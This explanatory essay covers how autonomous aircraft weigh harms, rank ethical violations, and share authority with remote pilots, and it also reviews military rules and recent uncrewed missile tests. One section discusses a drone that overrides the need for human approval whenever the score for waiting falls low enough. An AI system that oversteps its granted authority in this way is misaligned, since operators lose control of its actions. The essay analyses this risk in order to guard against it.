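The best remedy so far is to write a separate list for each phase of flight, with help from people who have flown. Moving ten metres to the left can hurt somebody while an aircraft is taxiing but is harmless at altitude. Dennis and colleagues developed their scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Others can easily check such short lists, but they still have to notice what is missing.

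### Whether everything shares a scale

The usual way to combine the items is a weighted sum. For an option *a*,

cost(*a*) = w₁x₁(*a*) + w₂x₂(*a*) + …

where each x is the expected amount of one kind of harm and each w is the price of one unit of it. Every harm then has an exchange rate with every other.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to put deaths and money into the same sum. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay £20 to remove that risk. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so £2 million is the value of a statistical life in that group. Governments use such figures to decide which road improvements are worth the money. At £2 million, a drone diversion costing £500 is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of killing someone by more than 1 in 4,000.

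The method works best for small risks to people who also share the benefits. It suits drone freight less well, because the people under the route carry the risk while the operator and its customers gain. The amount people would pay also depends on what they can afford. If planners used a different figure for each district, routes over poor districts would look cheaper. Using a single figure for everybody avoids this, but it still puts a price on the risk.

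A strict priority ordering ranks goods by importance without setting how much of one is worth a given amount of another. The aircraft compares its options on the most important good, such as human life, and considers the next good only to break a tie, just as alphabetical order considers the second letter only when the first letters are the same. No amount of saved freight can therefore outweigh even a slightly greater risk to a person.

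The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a drone and its cargo are together worth £6 million, and a statistical life is worth £2 million. In one emergency, the drone can ditch in a remote lake or land at a quiet airfield. In another, it can ditch in the sea or try to reach an airport by flying low over a crowded beach.

| Option | Chance of killing one person | Drone and cargo | Weighted cost |
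|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1 in a million | Lost | £6,000,002 |
| Airfield | 3 in a million | Saved | £6 |
| Sea | None | Lost | £6,000,000 |
| Airport beyond the beach | 1 in 2 | Saved | £1,000,000 |

With the weighted sum, the drone lands at the airfield and flies over the beach. With the strict ordering, it ditches both times.

The weighted sum gives the wrong answer in the beach case. It counts an even chance of killing a swimmer as a cost of £1 million, so the drone takes that chance to save £6 million of property, which few people would accept.

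The strict ordering gives the wrong answer in the lake example. The drone destroys £6 million of property to remove a two-in-a-million risk, which is £3 trillion per life saved. Almost any other safety measure would save more people for the money. Taken literally, a strict ordering would also stop the drone from ever flying, because every flight puts somebody at some risk.

Raising the price of a life to £100 million makes the drone land at the airfield in the first emergency and ditch in the sea in the second, which is probably what most people would want. But if the chance of killing a swimmer were 1 in 20, crossing the beach would cost £5 million, and the drone would still cross it. However high the price is set, the value of the freight will outweigh a small enough risk of killing someone.

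A mixed rule works better. The aircraft first rejects any option with more than, say, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, then uses a weighted sum to choose among the rest. This gives the airfield and the sea at the original £2 million. The limit is arbitrary, though, and the aircraft treats two options just either side of it very differently. In a bad enough emergency, every option may exceed the limit, and the aircraft then needs a way to choose the least bad one.

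### An aircraft that ranks its own violations

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. They ordered plans by the ethical principles each would violate, built this ordering into a decision-making program, and proved that the program picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. The 2013 paper was a forerunner of this work, and the details below come from it.

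The program is a "rational agent", which means it stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so an engineer can trace why it made a choice. It makes the high-level decisions, and ordinary control software flies the aircraft. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that programmers wrote in advance to comply with the Rules of the Air. It uses the ethical ranking only when no such plan applies or one it has tried is not working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it might violate, and the agent ranks them.

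An earlier military design, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, had an "ethical governor" that blocked any plan it classed as unethical. Dennis and colleagues allowed their aircraft to choose an unethical plan if it had no better option.

Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a graver violation. The agent compares two plans like this:

1. It finds the gravest concern that each plan would violate. If one plan's gravest violation is less grave than the other's, that plan is more ethical.
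2. If they tie, it moves down through the ranks until the plans differ. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical.
3. If they never differ, the plans are equally ethical.

In the first scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights line both edges, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three plans.

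| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Continue straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. Going straight on would violate only one concern, but it is the gravest of the four.

In the second scenario, the head-on encounter, the right turn fails and the planner offers three alternatives. A left turn breaks a rule of rank 2. A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks that too, as well as hitting something on the ground (rank 3) and flying below 500 feet (rank 2). The agent tries the left turn first, but the other aircraft matches that too. The agent then chooses the return to base, which ties with the landing at rank 4 but breaks no other rule.

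In the third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. It can land in a field with people in it (5), in a field crossed by power lines (4), or on an empty public road (4). The agent first rules out the field with people. The other two options both put critical infrastructure at risk, but the aircraft might also hit an object on the ground in the field with power lines, so the agent lands on the road.

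The proof used model checking, in which a program works through every state a system can reach, instead of sampling some of them as a simulation does. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the head-on scenario. They let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail, which covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. For each of the four concerns, they then checked that if the agent's chosen plan violates that concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates something at least as grave. This held for all four. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

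The proof is stronger evidence than a run of successful simulations, but it covers only how the agent chooses among the plans it receives, given their labels. If the planner labels a road as empty when there is a cyclist on it, the agent may land there without contradicting the proof. For the 2013 tests, Dennis and colleagues programmed stand-in planners to return the right plans for each scenario. They also assumed that designers know every kind of situation in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time, and they did not settle how well the method would scale.

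The labels are also all or nothing. A scratched wingtip and a destroyed aircraft count as the same violation, and so do a remote chance of hitting someone and a near certainty. With such labels, a weighted sum could produce the same ranking. In the brake failure, weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 give totals of 11 for turning left, 101 for turning right and 1,000 for going straight on. The strict ordering avoids the hangar problem only because someone has already decided how likely a collision must be before the planner reports it. That threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk, much like the value assigned to a life in a weighted sum.

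The proof does not check the ranks either, so it would not catch an error in them. In the 2013 paper, the printed program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. This is probably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But under the paper's own definition, an agent with the printed ranks would go straight on into the crewed aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that this was the most ethical plan available.

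### Mission against survival

An aircraft that can still fly safely may have to choose between finishing its job and protecting itself. Nagarajan and colleagues compare three kinds of drone flight, and the right balance between these two goals differs among them.

The simplest of these is a delivery of spare parts to an offshore wind farm. A damaged drone must not fly among the turbines, because they are critical infrastructure. It has to return to shore to land safely, and there is little it can do along the way to improve its chances. In an emergency, the existing concept for these flights allows the drone either to return home or, as a last resort, to crash deliberately into the sea to protect workers and turbines. Nagarajan and colleagues expect a bias towards saving the aircraft over finishing the delivery, partly because a crash could pollute the sea.

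Regional cargo flights leave more room for judgement because the drone can divert to airfields along the way. Late freight usually loses only part of its value, so diverting is often cheap. Ground services supply much of the information the drone needs to plan.

Cost and benefit are hardest to define for humanitarian flights. The delivery may be urgent enough to favour carrying on, but the drone may also be worth saving for later deliveries. It also cannot crash on purpose as a last resort, since there may be no known safe place for it to come down.

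A small calculation shows how these considerations pull against each other. Let M be the value of completing the delivery and D the value of the drone, and let p be the chance of losing the drone before it delivers if it carries on. Suppose that turning back saves the drone for certain but achieves nothing else, and so scores 0. Carrying on scores

(1 − p) × M − p × D

so it is the better choice when p is less than M / (M + D).

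If ordinary freight is worth 20 and the drone 100, the cargo drone should carry on as long as the chance of losing it is below about 17 percent. If the delivery is medicine worth 100 and a spare drone is available, the limit rises to 50 percent. If there is no spare and this drone is due to make ten more such deliveries, the total loss is 1,100 (100 for the drone and 1,000 for the deliveries), and the limit falls to about 8 percent. The aid agency should therefore accept far less risk when it has only one drone, even though the medicine is just as urgent.

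The operator could therefore set the values for each mission and update them when circumstances change, for example when a second drone arrives. The aircraft cannot determine on its own how many patients are waiting or what else the agency could send. Harm to bystanders needs separate treatment. Nagarajan and colleagues note that regulators will not approve relief flights that put people on the ground at additional risk, so the value of the medicine cannot justify a dangerous route.

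### Whose values

One answer is to copy experts, as Narayan did by inferring weights from the flight paths they chose. Narayan, Meyer and Campbell later published the method as a journal article, *Embedding human expert cognition into autonomous UAS trajectory planning* (2013).

Four people from one Australian research centre took part. Their experience ranged from planning drone flights to holding a private pilot's licence. Each worked through 120 simulated situations that differed in where the goal was, which way the aircraft had to face on arrival and how steeply it was already banking. In each situation, they picked the next manoeuvre from 516 options on a screen.

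The software scored every option on distance from the goal, direction of flight, bank angle, and difference in height from the goal. It then searched for weights under which a weighted sum would favour the planner's pick. Comparing all 516 options would have taken too long, so it compared the pick with 19 others chosen at random. It repeated this with 100 random sets and kept the weights that best reproduced the pick. In flight, the aircraft looked up the practice situation closest to its current one and used that situation's weights.

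The inferred weights matched the planners' choices better than a simple score that gave equal weight to distance and direction, and four criteria matched better than two. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because Narayan tested the weights on the same choices he had fitted them to, and extra criteria make any set of choices easier to fit. The simulated flights over new terrain are better evidence. With one planner's weights, the aircraft kept closer to the height of its goal, and with another's it avoided steep turns, as those planners had in the practice situations.

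This result also leaves open which planner the aircraft should copy. The four had different styles, and the method does not show whose was best.

Inferred preferences can also miss things that a planner cares about. The four criteria and the practice situations left out people on the ground, so a planner who would never fly low over a school had no way to show it. The software also treats a choice as a preference even if it reflects habit or a misreading of the screen.

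Narayan's modest aim was for the aircraft to behave in ways that a supervising operator would recognise and accept, because operators may override a machine whose decisions they disagree with. The people under the flight path, who took no part in the work, may want something different.

Asking more people would help, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting values from everyone with a stake in a system is not enough to guarantee that it behaves correctly, because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. A more realistic goal is to make the choices visible. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier express ethical principles as formal models that a machine can reason with. This helps show more precisely where a subjective judgement enters. An operator could then publish the weights and limits its aircraft use, and residents and regulators could object to a particular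 number.

### What the score leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the score might still be incomplete. Let S(*a*) be the score that the aircraft gives option *a*, and H(*a*) an expected cost that the designers care about but left out. The option's full value is S(*a*) − H(*a*). The aircraft chooses *a* over *b* if S(*a*) is higher, but its designers would prefer *b* whenever

H(*a*) − H(*b*) > S(*a*) − S(*b*)

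that is, whenever the difference in the missing cost is larger than the aircraft's margin between the two options.

Some omissions are therefore harmless. If every airport charges the same landing fee, leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. An omission is dangerous when avoiding the missing harm would worsen something the score does count. Flying around a town takes more fuel than flying across it, so a planner that counts fuel but not the risk to people on the ground will keep choosing routes over the town. A better search can make this worse, because it finds more routes that save a little fuel by increasing a harm that nobody included in the score.

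Narayan documented a mild case in which a simple score included distance and direction but left out bank angle. A steep turn points an aircraft at its goal sooner, but a very steep one can make it unstable. The score counted the benefit of steep turns but not their danger. In simulated flights over terrain, the aircraft banked more steeply than it did with weights inferred from a cautious planner, and it could choose turns at the limit of what its wings could bear. It flew more gently with a fuller score that included bank angle. The simulation also had fixed performance limits, so leaving out bank angle could never have led to a turn beyond them.

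Even a very small calculation of cost and benefit can contain a mistake. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost of a decision as a loss function, which assigns a number to each combination of an action and the true situation. The paper introduces the idea with a game in which a player has $20 and can either keep it or pay it to open a box that contains $100 or nothing. It values a win at $80, an empty box at $0 and keeping the money at $20, and concludes that the player should open the box if the chance of a win is at least 25 percent. The correct threshold is 20 percent, because a player who keeps the $20 ends with $20, while one who opens the box ends with either $100 or nothing.

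The correct figure is 20 percent. Canal and colleagues subtracted the $20 payment from the prize but not from the other two outcomes. The player ends up with $100, $0 or $20. At a 22 percent chance of winning, opening the box is worth $22 on average, but under the published rule the player keeps the $20. This error is easy to find because there are only three numbers, whereas an aircraft's score may combine dozens, many of them estimates.

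The best protection against an incomplete score is to use several checks that fail in different ways. Designers can ask pilots to look for top-ranked options they would refuse to fly, then add whatever was missing from the score. They can also set hard constraints against harms that no saving would justify. An operator who can refuse the aircraft's choice is another check, if they have time and can see what the score leaves out.

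### Proportionality in war

A successful mission by a military aircraft may foreseeably harm civilians. The law of armed conflict allows some attacks that will probably do so, but its proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2023).

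The Commission explains that an attack is proportionate if its advantages outweigh its harms. Calculating this as a weighted sum would require an exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage, which the law does not give. The word "excessive" is also open to much disagreement. Lawyers have argued for years over whether a machine could apply the rule. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, trace much of the debate to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that criticised autonomous weapons.

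The case for computing proportionality rests on splitting the judgement into parts. A computer can estimate civilian harm from the weapon's effects and the number of people nearby, much as a landing planner estimates the risk to people on the ground. A commander can assess the military advantage before the flight and set a limit on the acceptable harm for each target. The aircraft then only has to compare its estimate with the limit. Suppose the limit for a radar station is two expected civilian deaths and the aircraft's first estimate is 0.2. If a bus then stops beside the station and the estimate rises to 12, the aircraft calls off the attack. In some places, such as open sea with no civilian ships, there may be almost no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

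Supporters can also point to human failings. The Ministry of Defence noted in 2011 that a robot cannot hate, and that anger cannot drive it to an atrocity like the My Lai massacre, in which American troops killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese civilians. It concluded that, in theory, autonomy should make warfare more ethical and more lawful. This argument is weaker for replacing drone operators than for replacing soldiers on the ground, because the operators already have time to think and little to fear. The same document observes that they can watch a target for long periods from a fairly calm, air-conditioned cabin.

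The strongest argument for insisting on human judgement concerns the military advantage of an attack. Destroying the radar station may matter a great deal when friendly aircraft are about to fly past it, but hardly at all once their mission has been cancelled. The station looks the same from the air in both cases, and the commander may have set the limit hours earlier. The Ministry of Defence similarly wrote that a robot has no sense of why it is engaging a target and cannot imagine the repercussions. The Australian Human Rights Commission doubts that anyone can program current AI to evaluate the endless variety of situations that may arise.

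The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) that this law requires context-specific assessments. ICRC (2026) adds that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. This reading is influential, but governments disagree about whether existing law requires a person to make each judgement.

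*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that the law of targeting is relatively indeterminate, while AI needs clear parameters. Someone who programs a limit of two deaths replaces an open legal standard with a number. That makes decisions more consistent, but if the number is wrong, every aircraft that uses it will make the same mistake.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military decision-support systems that already generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for commanders. It reports concerns that such systems could lead to more civilian harm, and warns that the way a system frames the options may undermine careful judgement. Even when a person makes the final choice, the ranking they see still depends on how the system weights costs and benefits.

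A computer can estimate civilian harm better than military advantage, which depends on plans and politics that the aircraft cannot observe. The estimate of civilian harm is also more likely to change in the last seconds before an attack. An aircraft could therefore be allowed to call off an attack when its estimate of civilian harm rises, but not to raise the limit on that harm or start an attack that a commander has not approved. The arguments on both sides are compatible with this arrangement.

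## How is authority to act granted, limited and withdrawn?

An aircraft may have authority to call off an attack but not to start one. Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a British scheme that Patchett and Sastry drew on, also divides authority by task.

PACT grew out of work on fast-jet pilots who black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Engineers had proposed a "safety net" that would take over the controls until the pilot recovered. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, reports that pilots guardedly accepted the idea, but that overriding their authority "proved hard to sell". PACT avoids this problem because the pilot keeps authority and delegates work to the computer by agreeing beforehand what it may do. Taylor and colleagues call each agreement a contract, a term they borrowed from air defence crews.

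### Six levels

PACT's levels range from full pilot control to full computer control. Here is how the cargo drone would handle the storm on its way to airport B at each level.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What happens when C looks like the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing by itself | The remote pilot notices the storm, chooses C and enters the new route |
| 1, At call | Give advice if the pilot asks | The drone ranks its options when the remote pilot asks for them |
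| 2, Advisory | Give advice unasked | The drone recommends C, and the remote pilot enters the route |
| 3, In support | Give advice, and act if the pilot authorises it | The drone recommends C and turns once the remote pilot approves |
| 4, Direct support | Act on its own advice unless the pilot revokes it | The drone announces that it will turn for C, and turns unless the remote pilot objects |
| 5, Automatic | Act, though the pilot can interrupt | The drone turns for C, and the remote pilot can still stop it |

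At level 3 the drone takes over the work of changing course from the remote pilot, who still makes the decision. The bigger change comes at level 4, where the drone can divert without anyone approving that particular diversion. At level 5 the remote pilot may see little more than whether the function is on or has failed.

An operator can set different levels for different actions by the same drone, for example level 5 for dodging another aircraft, level 4 for circling and level 3 for diverting. Hard constraints, such as the closed motorway, apply at every level.

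Pilots can set the levels as personal defaults, choose them when planning a flight, or change them in the air with a switch, a touch screen or a spoken command. The levels can also change automatically, under rules that the pilot has agreed to. Taylor and colleagues give the example of chaff, the material that military aircraft release to confuse enemy radar. The computer normally releases it at level 5. If less than 30 percent remains, the level can drop to 4, 2 or 0, so the pilot gets more say as the supply runs down. A cargo operator could similarly let the drone divert automatically while two alternates are open, but require approval when only one is left.

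Authority can also rise under such rules. When sensors suggest that a pilot is badly disoriented, the proposed contract moves mission replanning from level 2 to level 4. At level 4 the pilot can still revoke the new plan, but an unconscious pilot can't, so for that pilot level 4 works like level 5. Taylor and colleagues worked through these rules on a mission storyboard, which is a reasonable way to find gaps but provides no evidence of how pilots would behave under them.

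An older and better-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At their level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, as at PACT level 3, and at their level 6 the human has time to stop it, as at PACT level 4. Most of the extra levels divide cases that PACT treats as one, such as a computer that always reports what it has done and one that reports only when asked. Their top level leaves the human out altogether, and PACT has no equivalent because the pilot can interrupt even at PACT level 5. Taylor and colleagues wanted a short scale that pilots could understand and control easily, which seems right for someone who has to remember during an emergency what the computer may do without asking.

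### What silence means

At PACT level 3 (management by consent), the system acts only after a human approves. At level 4 (management by exception), it acts unless a human objects within a set time, so it goes ahead if nobody answers.

Suppose the drone sends a message about diverting to C, but the remote pilot is dealing with another aircraft and doesn't see the message. Under management by consent, the drone stays on its last approved route, towards the storm, while under management by exception it turns for C. Requiring consent is the less cautious rule here, because continuing towards the storm is also a course of action. A consent rule therefore needs a second approval, given in advance, for what the drone does while it waits, such as circling in clear air for up to ten minutes.

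Management by exception needs a window long enough for a person to object, and PACT does not fix its length. A drone might start a 30-second countdown when it sends its message. If the radio link takes three seconds each way and the remote pilot needs 20 seconds to read the message and think, only four seconds are left to press the button. A slower link or a second message on the screen would leave the pilot too little time to object.

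It would be safer to start the countdown when the ground station confirms that the message is on the screen. If no confirmation arrives, the drone should not treat silence as agreement unless the operator has separately authorised it to act when the link is down. Even a confirmed message may go unread, so management by exception works best for actions that the remote pilot can reverse with little loss, such as an extra circle that wastes a little fuel, rather than ending the flight in a field and losing the drone.

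### Why permission should not be part of the score

Deducting points for acting without approval does not guarantee human control, because a large enough difference in scores can outweigh any finite penalty. In the earlier example, diverting to C scored 60 and continuing to B scored 50. With a 5-point penalty, diverting without approval still scores 55, so the drone diverts. A 20-point penalty lowers that score to 40, so the drone continues to B. But if the storm grows and the score for continuing drops to 30, the drone will divert without approval despite the 20-point penalty.

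If a drone exceeds its authority whenever the penalty for waiting is large enough, the size of the penalty decides what counts as a disaster, and the score may be wrong. Someone could still argue that a sensible aircraft should do this, as a good human deputy would also exceed their authority to prevent a disaster. But if the operator wants the drone to act alone in an emergency, it can grant that permission openly and state the conditions. Remote pilots would then know in advance when the drone might stop waiting for them.

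Patchett and Sastry helpfully made their authority check a separate requirement that gives a plain yes or no. The check still has to work with the ranking, and it is easy to combine them badly in two ways. If the computer deletes every unapproved option before ranking, the remote pilot never learns that a better option needed only permission. If it checks only the top-ranked option and that option isn't approved, the drone has no instruction to follow.

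A better procedure uses two lists. The first contains every option that satisfies the hard constraints, and the second contains only those the drone currently has authority to carry out. The drone carries out the option on the second list with the highest expected utility. If an option on the first list scores higher, the drone asks for authority to switch to it. With the original scores, the drone would continue towards B and ask to divert to C. Its request should include a deadline, because the drone may fly out of reach of C while it waits.

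Patchett and Sastry divided their system into nine subsystems, for functions such as navigation, communications and sensors, but none was devoted to checking authority. A "Master Executive" made the main decisions together with the human at the ground station.

*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a design in which a separate governance layer checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographical boundaries. The article is by Robert Merryweather, group technology director at BAE Systems, Patchett's old company. In his design, fast reflexes avoid collisions, tactical reasoning moves aircraft around, and slower planning reworks the mission. The governance layer applies the same checks whichever kind of reasoning produced the action. It is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always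 give the same answer.

This is the company's own account, on a page that invites customers to get in touch. It opens with a team of drones that finds a target, plans a strike and then stops because a human must make the next decision. The scene illustrates the idea, and Merryweather does not present it as a test.

The design makes sense because engineers can examine a short list of fixed rules far more thoroughly than a planner that learns or searches, and the rules still hold when the planner produces something strange. But the result of each check depends on its inputs. A drone with a wrong position estimate can cross a boundary and still pass the check, and a drone that cannot verify who sent an approval may obey an impostor. A drone also has no time to consult anyone before dodging another aircraft, so permission to do so has to be stored on board before the flight.

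### What an approval has to contain

A human pilot told to "divert to C" will fill in the rest, but an autonomous aircraft needs more detailed instructions. The approval for the cargo drone might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Authoriser | The remote pilot on duty, whose identity the drone can verify |
| Action | Fly to C by the route shown on the screen, and land |
| Limits | Stay within two kilometres of that route and land with at least 30 minutes of fuel |
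| Expiry | Begin the turn by 14:30, or ask again |
| Cancellation | The remote pilot withdraws approval, C closes, or a new fault appears |
| Fallback | Circle in clear air for up to ten minutes while asking for a new decision |

The expiry time can come from a simple fuel calculation. Suppose that at 14:00 the drone is circling with 90 minutes of fuel, and C is 30 minutes away. If F is the fuel on board, T the flying time to C and R the reserve, all in minutes, the drone can go on circling for

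F − T − R = 90 − 30 − 30 = 30 minutes

before a diversion would eat into its reserve. An approval that lasted until 15:00 would let the drone start a diversion that it no longer had the fuel to complete properly. If the drone were flying directly away from C instead of circling, each minute would use a minute of fuel and also add a minute to the trip back. The limit would then be half as long, or 15 minutes, assuming no wind and a constant speed. An approval can therefore run out much sooner than the clock suggests if the aircraft does something else in the meantime.

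Authorisation is hardest to manage when conditions change after approval. The remote pilot may approve a diversion based on what the screen shows at 14:00, but the drone may not turn until 14:10. By then the wind may have shifted or another aircraft may be in the way. The drone should therefore check the limits again just before it turns, because turning commits the fuel. If the new route is a few hundred metres from the approved one and still leaves enough fuel, the approval stands. If the drone now has to pass five kilometres to the south, over a town, the approval has lapsed even though the destination is the same.

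Setting these limits takes judgement. If they are very tight, the drone has to request approval again at every gust of wind, and the remote pilot may start approving requests without reading them. Very loose limits leave the drone to decide almost everything about how to respond to a storm. It helps to set tight limits on changes that would affect the pilot's decision and allow more leeway on the rest. For example, two extra kilometres over farmland probably don't matter, but any new route over houses does.

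An approval is easy to cancel before the turn, but ten minutes afterwards the aircraft may no longer be able to reach B. Because the aircraft must still fly somewhere, every cancellation needs either a replacement or a fallback that the operator has already approved. With a missile, the last safe moment to cancel is usually just before launch.

### Records and responsibility

The Ministry of Defence expected in 2011 that a complex weapon system would need a log of authorisations and decisions as an audit trail for any later legal enquiry. A civil operator would want such a log for accident investigators.

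An investigator would need the log to show when the remote pilot approved an action, the exact terms of the approval, the ranked list as it appeared on the screen, the sensor readings used for the ranking, the result of each authority check and what the aircraft then did. The log should also include refused, expired and unanswered requests. Under management by exception, the aircraft acts unless the remote pilot objects, so there is no approval message to record. The log must instead show when the notice of the planned action reached the screen and how long the remote pilot had to object. Both the aircraft and the ground station should keep a copy of the log, since the aircraft may crash and the link may drop.

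The 2011 note also contained a rule for military operations, under which legal responsibility stays with the last person to issue the command authorising a specific activity. If a commander orders a surveillance flight and a remote pilot later orders a strike, the remote pilot is responsible for the strike. An advantage of this rule is that someone can always be held responsible, as long as a person gave an order.

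A person can fairly be held responsible for an order only if the system continues to behave predictably after receiving it. The Ministry questioned whether systems would do so, because it expected predictability to fall as missions and their surroundings became more complex. It concluded that whoever holds legal responsibility on a long and complex mission must supervise it to some degree throughout. An armed aircraft would therefore need a two-way data link with its controlling authority, although the link might not have to be continuous.

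Management by exception fits the rule badly. If the remote pilot says nothing and the aircraft acts, the last command was the one that set up the arrangement, perhaps weeks earlier. Read literally, the rule makes the person who granted the standing permission responsible, not the person watching the screen. That may be fair if there was too little time to object. It seems less fair if the remote pilot saw the notice, knew the plan was wrong and let it go ahead.

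The Ministry also considered a suggestion that it could be unclear whether the pilot, the software's designer or the regulator is liable for a wrongful weapon release. It answered that, if the reasoning for crewed aircraft also applies, the designers have met their responsibilities once the authorities certify the system. But it added that certification covers the safety of the aircraft, for example whether a weapon damages it on release, and not how the weapon is used. So if a badly designed ranking leads a remote pilot to approve an unlawful strike, the pilot is responsible under the rule, even though certification is no assurance that the ranking was sound. The 2011 note is no longer current policy, but any rule that assigns responsibility only by the final approval has this weakness.

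Civil aviation attaches responsibility to a role. Under the Law Commission's 2026 recommendation, the remote pilot would be responsible for a commercial flight as its commander, whoever sent the latest command. This suits the cargo drone better, because a remote pilot who watched a bad diversion happen would be responsible for it even if they never approved it. It could be harsh on someone supervising several aircraft. The government would have to act on the recommendation before it changed the law.

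### Current rules

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, apart from some listed exceptions.

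The directive also has rules similar to the expiry and fallback described above. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input.

In its 2022 policy statement on AI, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide this involvement by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. This commitment is less definite than the Ministry's position in 2011, when it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain. Even then, it accepted automatic defences against incoming rockets and mortar shells, because nobody could respond in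 time.

Both governments therefore count a permission granted in advance as a form of human control. How much control it gives depends on its terms. Permission to attack any radar in a province for a week leaves the aircraft far more to decide than permission to attack one identified radar station in the next ten minutes. The two permissions could carry the same PACT level, so it makes sense to check an approval's terms before its level.

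The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has its own scale for AI in civil aviation. Its 2024 guidance describes three levels, each in two parts.

| European level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person decide |
| 2A | Carries out decisions automatically under a person's direction |
| 2B | Decides and acts under a person's supervision |
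| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

A cargo drone that waits for approval before it diverts is roughly at level 2A, and one that diverts unless the remote pilot objects is roughly at 2B. Level 3B goes beyond anything in PACT. The agency wrote its 2024 guidance for levels 1 and 2, so a designer who wanted a drone to divert unsupervised would have found a category for it but no detailed guidance. The guidance sets out what the agency expects applicants to show, and it is not binding law.

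### Missile tests in 2025 and 2026

Several uncrewed combat aircraft have fired air-to-air missiles in tests. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) reports that an Australian aircraft destroyed a target drone on 8 December 2025, in a test that combined crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Little information about the shot was made public.

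On 15 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A, built by Anduril, had fired a real missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A is one of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. According to the Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, can decide to release a weapon. This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which would allow an autonomous weapon that had passed the required reviews.

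In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, said the tests helped show that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders the shot and the aircraft then handles the steps needed to fire, which is PACT level 3. They would be harder to reconcile if the pilot could define a whole class of targets and leave the aircraft to choose among them. The Air Force did not explain in the release how wide the parameters can be, how long an order remains valid, or whether the aircraft may choose when to fire.

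Anduril's account supports the narrower reading. Mark Shushnar, the company's vice president of autonomous airpower, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the aircraft's software received a target track and that an operator tasked the aircraft to engage. The operator was beyond line of sight. One shot at a simulated target in secluded airspace shows that the aircraft can carry out such an order. It is much weaker evidence of how well an operator would judge a real target in a fight when several aircraft needed decisions at once.

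A second design, the General Atomics YFQ-42A, fired the same type of missile at a digital target in November 2026. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes how testing progressed from flights with inert weapons to the live shot. The earlier flights checked whether the aircraft executed the operator's commands precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). The July statement about human control covered the whole programme, so it should apply to this aircraft. The Air Force has ordered both designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

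The person giving the orders no longer has to be on the ground. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force gave the pilot of an F-22 fighter tactical control of a YFQ-44A in a demonstration. The Ministry of Defence had already written in 2011 that the pilot of an uncrewed aircraft might be sitting in a crewed one. A nearby fighter pilot may have a better view of the situation than someone at a distant ground station, but must also fly their own aircraft.

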